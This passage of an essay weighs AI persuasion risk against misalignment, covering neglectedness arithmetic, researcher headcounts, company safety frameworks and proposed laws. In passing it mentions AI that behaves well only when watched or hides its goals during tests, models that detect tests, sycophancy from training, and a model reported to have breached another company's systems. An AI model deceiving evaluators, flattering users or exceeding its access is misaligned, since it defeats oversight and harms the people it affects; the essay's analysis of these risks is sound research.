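Shah also suspected that persuasion stood out only because he had talked about it with Dai. He expected that discussing other people's worries at similar length would give him 10 to 300 more risks of similar size and plausibility. As he understood his definition, each catastrophe counts under at most one risk, so the chances of all these risks can't add up to more than 100%. This limits the chance of each to at most somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 300.

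He expected the real chance to be lower than this limit, because reaching it would make a catastrophe certain. If the risks on his imagined list had a combined chance of 20%, for example, the average would be between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,500. His figure of 1 in 1,000 is near the bottom of that range.

The argument guards against a real bias, since almost any danger seems more likely after a week spent imagining it. But it depends on the length of a list that nobody has written down. MIT's list, a partial check, has only 24 entries for AI risks of every kind, and several of them, such as systems that work less well for some groups of people, have no obvious route to existential catastrophe.

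The length of any such list also depends on how finely its author divides things up. Six of the 24 entries fall largely under epistemic risk:

- false or misleading information
- loss of a shared reality
- disinformation and influence at scale
- fraud and targeted manipulation
- overreliance on AI
- loss of human agency

Treating these six as one problem gives it their combined share of the total, instead of a small share for each. Shah treats alignment as a single problem. If the 300 rivals he compares it with include propaganda, flattery and companion bots as separate items, the fair comparison for each is with one kind of alignment failure, such as an AI that behaves well only while it is being watched.

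The limit is also less firm than it looks, because some catastrophes count in full towards more than one risk. If every catastrophe required a misaligned AI, a misinformed public and a weak regulator, the limit for each of those risks would be three times as high.

### Catastrophes that would happen anyway

Shah argues that a catastrophe that follows AI persuasion problems may be overdetermined, meaning that it would have more than one sufficient cause. A society that is terrible at coordinating may have many problems that are each enough to ruin it. If AI persuasion turns out to be a big problem and a catastrophe follows, that suggests people were bad at cooperating in general. They had probably also mishandled other dangers, so solving persuasion alone would not have saved them.

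Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose countries and companies cooperate well in 800 of 1,000 possible futures and badly in the other 200. AI persuasion is enough to cause a catastrophe in 8 of the 800 and 40 of the 200. But some other danger would cause a catastrophe anyway in 10% of the futures with good cooperation and 90% of those with bad cooperation. Solving persuasion would therefore prevent a catastrophe in about 7 of the 8 futures and only 4 of the 40. Counting only these preventable catastrophes, the persuasion risk falls from 48 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000.

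Shah thought this applied much less to alignment, which he saw as more of a direct technical challenge that even a well-run society might fail. If misalignment is enough to cause a catastrophe in a tenth of each kind of future (80 and 20), solving alignment would save 72 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. This adjustment raises the ratio of alignment to persuasion from about 2 to 1 (100 against 48) to between 6 and 7 to 1 (74 against 11).

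The argument is strong enough that anyone who starts from Dai's range should probably move some way towards Shah's estimate. But here it changes the ratio by a factor of only about three, even though almost all the badly run futures are doomed. The ratio would reach 100 only if the argument were combined with a very low starting estimate for persuasion.

The adjustment is smaller if misalignment also causes most of its harm where cooperation is poor. This is plausible, because companies racing one another may skip precautions they know about. Christiano guessed that the chance of takeover would be about 50% with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% given the efforts he expected, though he admitted that "no policy effort" was hard to define. He thought the risk of takeover depended heavily on how well institutions respond, as well as on technical research.

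AI persuasion may also be one of the reasons people cooperate badly. In Shah's argument, a persuasion disaster is mainly a symptom that a society was already failing. But if Kokotajlo is right that worse collective reasoning makes all of a society's problems harder to solve, solving persuasion would move some futures from the badly run group to the well-run one and reduce their other dangers too. In the example, moving 10 of the 200 badly run futures would prevent about 8 more catastrophes. Solving persuasion would then prevent about 19 instead of 11, and the ratio of alignment to persuasion would fall to about 4 to 1.

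### The same calculation with other numbers

In Shah's calculation, alignment work's tenfold advantage in targeting cancels out its tenfold greater difficulty, so the result equals whichever catastrophe ratio is used. Dai's range gives a result between 1 and 5, and Barnes's estimate gives 10, though she was measuring a narrower threat than Shah's definition covers. The results change more if the targeting advantage is removed. In the table, alignment work remains ten times harder to produce throughout.

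| Catastrophe ratio | Targeting ratio of 10 | Targeting ratio of 3 | Targeting ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Shah) | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 (Barnes) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 (Dai's upper figure) | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (Dai's lower figure) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A value below 1 means that extra work on persuasion does more good than extra work on alignment. With Shah's catastrophe ratio, alignment work does more good in every column. With Barnes's, the two kinds of work do equal good once they are equally well targeted. With Dai's, work on persuasion can do more good even though persuasion is the smaller danger.

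Dai has since given another reason to doubt that extra alignment work does more good. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system while such a problem is plainly unsolved, so solving it mainly brings the release forward. Work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, because less obvious problems remain. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists AI's competence at philosophy among the problems still largely illegible, and Dai thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may depend on this competence.

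If this is right, the size of the two dangers matters much less than whether leaders can see them. But the argument assumes that leaders will hold back a system until the problems they understand are solved. A company that fears losing to a rival may release a system with a known flaw, and in that case work on fixing the flaw does reduce the risk. Some alignment problems are also hard to see, such as an AI that hides its goals during tests, and Dai's argument supports work on those as much as work on persuasion.

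### What evidence since 2021 has changed

The targeting ratio has probably fallen. Shah was right to worry that early work on persuasion would aim at the wrong thing. Someone who spent 2021 building defences against personalised propaganda would have prepared for a technique that added less than half a point in the large British experiments. Researchers now know that models persuade mostly by supplying many factual claims, and that training on ratings can produce flattery, so they can target their work better. But alignment researchers have also learned from working with more capable systems, and nobody has measured which field gained more.

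The evidence on AI's persuasiveness is mixed. AI systems are now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, which makes the early steps of Shah's chain more likely. But most of the effect fades within months, and few people accept an invitation to talk politics with a chatbot. It is also unclear whether AI is better at misleading people or at protecting them, since similar conversations can weaken or strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

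The difficulty ratio and the number of rival risks are still guesses. The biggest guess is the probability that widespread AI persuasion would lead to an existential catastrophe, which no experiment tests directly. Two people who agree about every measured effect will still have estimates of the persuasion risk that differ a hundredfold if one puts that probability at 10% and the other at 0.1%.

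## What neglectedness means for these risks

An extra researcher can do more good working on a danger ten times smaller than another if far fewer people already work on it. This may be true of AI persuasion compared with misalignment, but the number of people working on persuasion could be about ten or several thousand, depending on whom one counts.

### The formula for marginal value

Holden Karnofsky developed the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in 2014, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The clearest statement of the units is by Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. With workers as the resource, the three terms are:

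- **Importance:** good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- **Tractability:** % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in workers
- **Neglectedness:** % increase in workers ÷ extra worker

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra worker, which is the marginal value. For example, suppose solving 1% of a problem saves 50 lives, and a 1% increase in workers solves 0.1% of it. If 100 people already work on the problem, one more is a 1% increase and saves five lives. If 1,000 people already work on it, one more is a 0.1% increase and saves half a life.

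Because the units cancel, the formula is true by definition. It is only useful for comparing fields of different sizes if tractability stays about the same as a field grows. This happens when returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the workforce solves about the same share of the problem. If the good done by N workers is S × k × ln N, where S is the problem's scale and k its tractability, one more worker adds about S × k ÷ N. If two problems are equally tractable, k drops out of the comparison, and the next worker's value is in proportion to the problem's scale divided by the number of people already working on it.

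Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might follow this pattern. If a field has as many problems that take ten to a hundred years of work as problems that take one to ten, and the harder problems are no more valuable, solving the harder group takes about ten times as much work for the same benefit. Real fields sometimes behave like this. In US drug development, which Cotton-Barratt gives as an example, new approvals have come at a roughly steady rate although spending has grown exponentially.

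The pattern is least reliable at the very start of a field, and work on AI persuasion may still be at that stage. Cotton-Barratt cites research by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new fields. On a logarithmic curve, the next worker in a field of 10 adds 60 times as much to that field as the next worker in a field of 600 adds to theirs. If both fields followed the same square-root curve, the next worker in the smaller field would add less than eight times as much.

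Tractability can also differ between problems, but most should fall within a hundredfold range. Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if the resources devoted to it double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same chance, and few solvable problems are that hard. If a problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would almost certainly solve it, which is true of few problems that still need solving.

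Finnveden used this hundredfold range in his 2023 memo on neglected topics. He called the topics' tractability very unclear, though probably lower than alignment's. A range that wide could overturn most rankings based on scale and headcount alone, so a small field doesn't automatically rank higher.

### Why a neglected problem can be a poor choice

Starting work on a new problem requires groundwork that joining an established field doesn't. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes this groundwork from experience with obscure animal welfare issues, such as the treatment of fish used as bait. The first people to take up a problem have to build the knowledge from scratch. They often have to found an organisation in which everyone is a beginner and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Until this groundwork is done, each additional worker may achieve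 more than the last.

A commenter on Kwa's post gives a COVID vaccine as an extreme example. Nobody had spent anything on one when the virus appeared, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Work on persuasion could also achieve little below a certain level of funding. A year-long trial of whether an assistant shifts its users' politics might need thousands of participants, and half the budget might pay for a study too small to detect a shift.

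This objection matters more for a lone researcher than for a funder who can pay for a whole team. It also applies to some kinds of persuasion work more than others. Psychologists and political scientists already know how to run survey experiments, and could test a new model this way within months. Nobody has comparable experience in preventing AI from entrenching an ideology for generations.

A problem may also be neglected because nobody has a good way to work on it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* says neglectedness is a good sign only when others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. It gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health but may be neglected for a good reason, since many scientists think it is very hard to prevent. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said he and his colleagues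 at Bell Labs never worked on teleportation, however valuable it would have been, because they had "no attack" on it.

The dangers of AI persuasion are neglected for both good and bad reasons. Future generations can't vote or pay for research, so governments and companies have little incentive to protect them from a permanent mistake. That is a bad reason for neglect if you care about those generations. But some researchers who take the danger seriously may not have worked on it because they couldn't think of a useful project. Finnveden argued that so little work had been done that more would be valuable mainly for showing whether the problem is tractable. This is a good argument for a few exploratory projects, but not yet for a field of hundreds of people.

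*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a 2018 forum post, adds that diminishing returns don't guarantee better opportunities in the smaller field. Suppose ten people have already done the only three useful projects in one field, while 600 people in another still have dozens of useful projects left. The next worker would accomplish more in the larger field, even though returns diminish in both.

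### How many people work on persuasion

The lowest figure comes from Finnveden, who estimated that people in effective altruism had spent less than ten full-time years, in total, on how human deliberation could go wrong during very fast technological change. He knew of nothing very relevant outside the movement, but said the answer depended on what sort of work one counts.

His estimate is a total of all the work done up to 2023, so it shouldn't be read as "about ten people". It is also out of date. The 2026 paper on epistemic risk by Yang and colleagues has thirty authors, and if each spent only four months on the subject, together they added another ten full-time years.

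Kokotajlo counted more broadly in 2020 and doubted that the problem was very neglected, because many people were already raising the alarm about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms. A count this broad would include psychologists who test corrections to false news stories, computer scientists who build detectors for fake videos, and social media employees who track down propaganda accounts. This group is too loosely defined to count reliably, but it clearly has far more than ten people.

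Cuts to US research funding in 2025 roughly illustrate the difference. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reports that in April the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, said it would stop supporting work to combat misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. The agency also said it was cancelling grants to make sure it spent taxpayers' money efficiently, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025).

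The best-known totals from these cuts don't measure misinformation research:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 430 grants, $328 million | NSF cancellations on all subjects in April 2025 |
| 402 grants, $233 million | What the Department of Government Efficiency called "D.E.I." (diversity, equity and inclusion) grants at the NSF |
| Over 3,800 grants, about $3 billion unspent | All grants that the NSF and the National Institutes of Health ended or froze in 2025 |

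The last row comes from Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. The closest thing to a figure for misinformation is Nextgov/FCW's report that the NSF cancelled nearly two dozen projects on subjects including disinformation, election security and cybersecurity scholarships. If these were average-sized for the cancelled grants, they were worth about $18 million, enough to pay 60 people $100,000 a year for three years. If only a third of the money was for research on disinformation, it would still have supported about 20 people. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that one agency's cancelled grants could have paid for more people than the narrow count includes.

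Cuts make a field more neglected, so the formula assigns more value to the next person who joins it. The effect is modest unless the cuts are very deep. If a field shrank from 2,000 people to 1,500, the next worker would be worth a third more.

The cuts may matter more because they left trained people without money to finish their projects. Eos (2025) quotes a researcher who was testing ways to counter online misinformation and lost an NSF fellowship eight months into a two-year appointment. A private funder who paid for the rest of such a project would avoid most of the set-up costs that Šimčikas describes. But young researchers may hesitate to enter a field that a major funder has just abandoned.

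### How many people work on alignment

Estimates of how many people work on alignment are better, though still rough. According to a September 2025 tally of AI safety organisations, about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety, twice as many as in 2022. About 500 more did non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy.

The technical figure includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind numbers were so low. The tally also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one place and 40 in another. The most serious criticism came from an academic who works on technical safety, who pointed out that the tally counts people at organisations known for AI safety and so misses many university researchers who do the same work without the label. The person who compiled the tally agreed.

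Judging by conference papers, the tally misses a lot of people. In 2026, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The share about AI safety rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. The researchers found the full text of 954 of the 2026 safety papers, and only 150 of those had a confirmed link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on their list.

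If the other papers took as much work as those 150, nearly 4,000 people would be working on technical safety, about six times the tally. That is probably too high, because safety organisations publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, which the survey didn't cover. But the true number could easily be well over 1,000.

The survey sorted safety papers into 17 categories, none of them for persuasion. The largest category, interpretability (the study of how models work internally), had 657 papers, and "scheming and deception" had 34. Some persuasion papers may have been classified outside safety, under truthfulness or ethics, and many of the main experiments appear in general science journals rather than at machine learning conferences. Still, the missing category suggests that machine learning researchers don't yet see persuasion as a distinct branch of safety.

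Some people belong in both the alignment and persuasion counts. The September tally lists 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which also supported the experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters. If any of those staff study persuasion, counting them only toward alignment makes alignment look more crowded and persuasion more neglected than they are.

The alignment field is still small compared with the effort to make AI more capable. In the March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This is a reason to put more people into safety in general, but it doesn't help in choosing between alignment and persuasion, since both fields are tiny compared with capabilities work.

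### How the headcount changes the ranking

Suppose misalignment has a scale of 100 and persuasion a scale of 10, in line with Barnes's tenfold estimate, and both are equally tractable. These assumptions and the accompanying headcounts are illustrative.

If 600 people work on alignment, the next one is worth 100 ÷ 600, or about 0.17. If 10 people work on persuasion, the next one is worth 10 ÷ 10, or 1, which is six times as much. But if 2,000 people work on persuasion, the next one is worth only 0.005, and an extra alignment researcher does about 33 times as much good.

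Switching from the narrow count to the broad one therefore changes the result two hundredfold. Published estimates of how much larger the misalignment danger is vary by less than that. The table shows in which field one more worker would be more valuable, and by what factor, if 600 people work on alignment.

| How much larger the misalignment danger is | 10 people on persuasion | 60 people on persuasion | 2,000 people on persuasion |
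|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times (Shah) | Alignment, 1.7 | Alignment, 10 | Alignment, 333 |
| 10 times (Barnes) | Persuasion, 6 | Equal | Alignment, 33 |
| 5 times (Dai's upper figure) | Persuasion, 12 | Persuasion, 2 | Alignment, 17 |
| Equal (Dai's lower figure) | Persuasion, 60 | Persuasion, 10 | Alignment, 3.3 |

If 2,000 people work on persuasion, alignment ranks higher even if the two dangers are equally large, because alignment is then the more neglected field. If 10 people do, alignment ranks higher only on Shah's ratio, and then by a small margin.

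The results in the first column are fragile because they come from dividing by a very small number. Finding ten more people who work on persuasion would halve them. To guard against this, 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. On its scale, that is about the same as ten full-time staff. The narrow count is already close to that minimum, so there is no good reason to treat persuasion as more neglected than that.

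### Matching the count to the problem

Estimates of a problem's importance and of how many people work on it have to use the same definition of the problem. *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to common mistakes in these estimates, warns that it is easy to define a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting who works on it. For example, someone might claim enormous benefits for "improving institutional decision-making" but count only the people who use that phrase, leaving out auditors, civil service reformers and everyone else who makes institutions work better.

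Estimates for persuasion can easily go wrong in the same way. Finnveden's claim that at least 10% of the future is at stake covers every way human deliberation could fail without misalignment, but his count of workers includes only those who have very fast technological change in mind. It leaves out legal scholars who study how to keep a constitution open to amendment, even though they work on part of the broader problem. Dividing the stakes of the broader problem by this narrow count would greatly overstate the value of an additional worker.

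One solution is to define both the stakes and the headcount narrowly, and ask how much harm the people who study AI persuasion could prevent. The other is to define both broadly, and compare everything at stake in public reasoning with the number of people who work to protect it. Neither puts persuasion ahead by a factor of 60, as in the bottom left of the table, because that result combines the large stakes of the broad problem with the tiny headcount of the narrow one.

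Broad definitions can mislead in another way, which *ITN 201* calls the "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose someone who wants funding for chatbot experiments redefines the problem to include making sure that humanity uses the resources of space wisely. The stakes rise a thousandfold, and almost nobody works on the added part. If Kwa's rule limits the drop in tractability to a hundredfold, the problem now looks ten times more promising. But the money would still pay for the same experiments. The mistake is applying the rule to a problem the proposed work barely touches.

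80,000 Hours warns of the opposite bias, since a well-chosen narrow problem usually looks more pressing than a broad one. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it. Comparing the most neglected part of the persuasion problem with all of alignment would be unfair, because alignment also has neglected parts. In the conference survey, only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers were about control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Much control research appears elsewhere, but if the small number of people working on persuasion is a reason to choose it, the same reason applies to considering control.

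### How much each person's work counts

A headcount gives everyone in a field equal weight, but 80,000 Hours notes that the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. Some people's work is also more relevant than others'. A psychologist who tests warning labels on false headlines may contribute something to defences against AI companions, but much less than someone who studies the companions directly.

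80,000 Hours calls work on neighbouring problems "indirect effort". Its example is research on ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical scientists working on something else. It usually leaves such work out of the headcount and lowers the tractability score instead, since others may already have tried the most promising ideas. Including these people in the headcount, weighted by relevance, should lead to roughly the same answer.

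Counting related researchers as even a small fraction of a direct researcher can change the ranking. Suppose ten people work directly on AI persuasion, 2,000 more do related research, and 600 work on alignment, which is ten times larger in scale. If 40 related researchers contribute as much as one direct researcher, persuasion has the equivalent of 60 people, and the two fields are equally good choices. If it takes only 20, the total is 110, and alignment is ahead by a factor of 1.8.

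The related research plausibly counts for at least this much in measuring how persuasive AI is. The survey methods and many of the ideas in recent AI experiments come from political science and psychology, and so does the evidence that campaign contact rarely changes votes. But the same 2,000 researchers may contribute almost nothing to understanding how a society could escape a doctrine that AI tutors have taught for generations. AI persuasion is therefore much less neglected as a subject for experiments than as a possible cause of permanent harm.

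The 600 alignment researchers should also be weighted by their work's relevance to preventing takeover. They include people who work on AI security or stop users from tricking chatbots into giving dangerous answers. This work is useful, but much of it has little to do with takeover. If only half of the total effort bears on takeover, the two fields are equally good choices when 30 people work on persuasion, rather than 60.

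### Growth, pay and room for new people

Current headcounts can be misleading because a researcher who starts training now won't enter the field for a few years. The number of people at technical safety organisations has grown by about 21% a year, a rate that would double it in less than four years. If the persuasion field stayed the same size, that doubling would halve the value of adding another alignment researcher without changing the value of adding another persuasion researcher. AI systems may also do much of the work on both problems later, which could make some of today's effort unnecessary.

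AI persuasion may not stay neglected. *ITN 201* warns that people tend to overrate the neglectedness of problems that are already gaining attention, and AI's influence on voters is an obvious subject for journalists and regulators. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill expects attention to many of his neglected areas to grow substantially. But attention isn't the same as useful work, and extensive news coverage of fake campaign videos would do little to show whether AI assistants slowly change their users' values.

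Pay is one reason to expect alignment work to keep growing. MacAskill writes that some employers offer new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, for high-status work alongside other talented people. Public campaigning pays much less and attracts much more hostility.

High pay makes alignment researchers easier to replace. Suppose a researcher turns down an alignment job at an AI company, and the company hires someone 80% as good. Alignment loses only a fifth of what she would have done there. If she instead takes a job on AI persuasion risks that nobody else would have taken, everything she does in it is extra. On these numbers, moving would be worthwhile even if an hour of alignment work were four times as valuable as an hour of work on persuasion risks.

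This argument is weaker for alignment work that companies don't pay for. A theorist at a small nonprofit may be as hard to replace as anyone working on persuasion. The argument also assumes that the replacement wouldn't otherwise have done good safety work, but hiring that person might leave a gap somewhere else.

The strongest practical argument against moving many people into work on AI persuasion is that there are few places for them to work. MacAskill calls this a lack of "absorptive capacity", meaning that a field can't make good use of many new people or much new money. He considers it the main reason for caution about his list of neglected areas, which lack the organisations and fellowships that make it easy to start in AI safety. A commenter on Kwa's post had the same problem when assessing ways to adapt to extreme heat, because they found no organisation working on it and so had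 nowhere to give money.

Alignment also has trouble absorbing newcomers. A review of hiring in the field in spring 2026 projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year, several times the number of technical staff in the September 2025 tally. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review also found a shortage of experienced researchers to supervise the graduates. An additional junior applicant may therefore add very little to alignment, while a good supervisor could make many others productive.

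MacAskill expects a period in which people talk a lot about the neglected areas while a few build organisations or work out which approaches are viable. Most people would follow other careers in the meantime and be ready to switch. He compares this to work on AI takeover around 2014. If he is right, work on persuasion needs a few people who can start research groups and train others more than it needs many new graduates. An experienced political scientist who could run a lab might do more good working on persuasion than on alignment, even if a student choosing a first job would do better to join an established alignment team.

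## What can be done now, and what can be left to later AI systems

Someone who decides to work on AI persuasion could start today by training and testing models, pressing for company rules or laws, or building tools that help people find out what is true. But if AI systems will soon do most research, it may be better to leave some of this work to them and spend scarce human hours on alignment.

### Training and testing models

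When a company changes how a popular assistant behaves, the change reaches all its users at once. Developers can already train models to flatter less and to refuse requests for propaganda, but they need good tests to tell whether the training worked.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that tested for manipulation specifically. Google DeepMind ran them with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to no AI, a model instructed to manipulate them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards, the researchers measured attitudes again and recorded participants' choices, for example in simulated investments.

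The models used manipulative tactics most when the researchers told them to, so training models to refuse such instructions should prevent some manipulation. The models had the least success on health topics. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so a company can't test a model on investment advice and assume it is safe to discuss elections. King also warns that behaviour in a laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

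Google DeepMind has published everything needed to repeat the studies, so outsiders can check its results. But a good measure of manipulation is also a good training target. Someone could use records of successful manipulation to make a small model more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their earlier conversations.

Companies may also report their tests selectively. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety report on Google's newest model, Mowshowitz accuses the company of changing which older model it used for comparison so that the new one always won, most clearly on sycophancy. Mowshowitz also notes that the new model recognises tests much more often, with unclear effects on the results. A model that detects a test may manipulate less during it than elsewhere.

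Independent evaluators could avoid the first problem. Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) suggests several measurements they could use. In one, people talk to an AI about a subject and then answer questions on it. If they do worse than people who never talked to the AI, the AI is probably misleading them, even if every sentence it wrote was true. This would detect a feed of accurate but one-sided crime reports, which ordinary fact-checking would not catch.

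The researcher Tom Davidson has proposed training AI to point out arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. A developer could take questions with known answers and have a model argue for the right answer to some readers and the wrong answer to others. The AI would then be trained to warn readers about techniques that worked equally well in both cases, such as saying that all the clever people already agree. Because the method needs known answers, its value for moral and political questions depends on whether the same techniques appear there.

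Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values that include honesty and helping users make their own decisions. The company said its current models don't yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Manipulation has many hard cases. For example, most people would want a doctor's chatbot to frighten a smoker with accurate statistics, even though appealing to fear can be manipulative.

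### Company thresholds for dangerous persuasion

OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. The first version of OpenAI's framework for severe risks covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, but the company removed persuasion in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit these criteria, and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

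The definition of severe harm is a more likely obstacle than measurement, since researchers have already measured AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people. A government that used AI tutors to entrench a doctrine for generations might kill nobody and cost the economy nothing, so the harm wouldn't count as severe even though it would be impossible to remedy. Persuasion that led people to refuse a vaccine could contribute to thousands of deaths, though the disease would be the direct cause. OpenAI's decision therefore follows largely from how it defines harm, and is weak evidence that the danger is small.

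The argument for society-wide solutions is stronger, because one company's safeguards can't stop people from using persuasive models that anyone can download. But the same is true of models that help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI still tracks that risk.

Tracking a danger can change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run of one type, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It did so after finding that a coming system called Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and after another of its models had breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Under the 2025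 framework, no finding about persuasion would trigger anything comparable. Persuasion isn't among the "research categories" that OpenAI studies in case they need tracking later. The company is rewriting the framework, but the changes it announced in August concern monitoring, alignment and security.

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now deals with persuasion mainly through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It has also supported state bills on labelling where content comes from. These measures can stop a customer who runs a propaganda operation, but they do less about an assistant that slowly changes its users' values without anyone misusing it.

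Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* that September. In the current version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google would then have to write and review a case that the model is safe before releasing it to the public. Google recommends the same protection against theft for these models as for those that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, but less than for those that could speed up AI research. Its reason is that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

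Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It covers people who misuse a model, so a chatbot that learned flattery by accident falls outside it. It covers only influence in conversation with the model, which leaves out AI-written articles and posts. Google considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks, enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. That is a significant gap if the companies behind popular assistants are best placed to slant people's views. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds that the whole framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

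The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Google both signed, so OpenAI has committed in Europe to assessing a risk that it no longer tracks in its own framework. The code puts manipulation and loss of control on the same list, which is the closest any regulator has come to treating the two dangers as comparable.

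### Laws on AI persuasion

In *Project ideas*, Finnveden (2024) suggested several laws without claiming to know which would work. We can now judge some of them from later trials.

The simplest idea is to tell people when they are talking to an AI, which California already requires in some cases. This would probably reduce persuasion only slightly, since the chatbots in Hause Lin and colleagues' study shifted voters who knew that an AI would try to persuade them.

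Finnveden also proposed requiring chatbots paid for by political campaigns to cite a source for every claim, or to take consistent positions with different users. Citations would help journalists and rival campaigns catch false claims, but few voters would look up dozens of sources after one conversation. A consistency rule would stop a campaign from promising opposite things to farmers and city dwellers, but it would do little to reduce persuasion overall, because tailoring messages adds so little to it.

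The evidence better supports a rule that Finnveden didn't list, which would limit how much a campaign's chatbot may write and how fast. When researchers held an AI to human speed and length, its lead over expert debaters disappeared. But the limit would also slow honest explanations, and in the United States it would probably face a legal challenge as a restriction on political speech.

A further proposal would ban organisations from paying an AI company to change what its chatbot tells people. It targets assistants people already trust, where persuasion is likely to matter most. The ban would not stop a company from slanting answers for its own reasons, so it would need to be combined with outside testing.

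A government could use a law against manipulation to entrench its own ideology. Finnveden warns in a later essay that a ban on blatant falsehoods by AI could do good if fair judges applied it only to clear cases, but great harm if officials used it to push a political agenda. The EU's AI Act is narrower. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, so a regulator has to show harm, not just falsehood. This protects free debate better, but harm is hard to prove when the victims don't notice what happened.

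### Tools for finding out what is true

Work on AI for epistemics aims to give people better help than the persuaders have. Finnveden imagines an organisation that uses AI to publish thorough, checkable reviews of the evidence on many topics, as GiveWell does for charities. A government could also set up a non-partisan agency to give AI-assisted advice, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of US legislation. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible under both parties, and none disagreed.

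That precedent shows that an official source can keep experts' trust for decades, but it is weaker evidence about voters' trust. There is little direct evidence that AI tools improve people's reasoning. The AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories were designed by researchers for that purpose.

Some tools could do harm even if they worked as intended. If an assistant points out contradictions in its user's beliefs, a user who firmly believes in one conspiracy may resolve each contradiction by adding another conspiracy. An assistant that screens out manipulation could also screen out any argument its user finds repugnant, including correct ones. Finnveden worries that people might lock in their present views this way, or that communities might press their members to do so.

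The tools could also reduce the risk of misaligned takeover, which complicates any comparison with alignment work. Finnveden argues that hardly anyone wants AI to take over, so most of the risk comes from people who underestimate it. He wrote in 2024 that his estimate of the probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about the danger. On that view, a trusted source of advice about AI risk would serve part of the purpose of alignment research.

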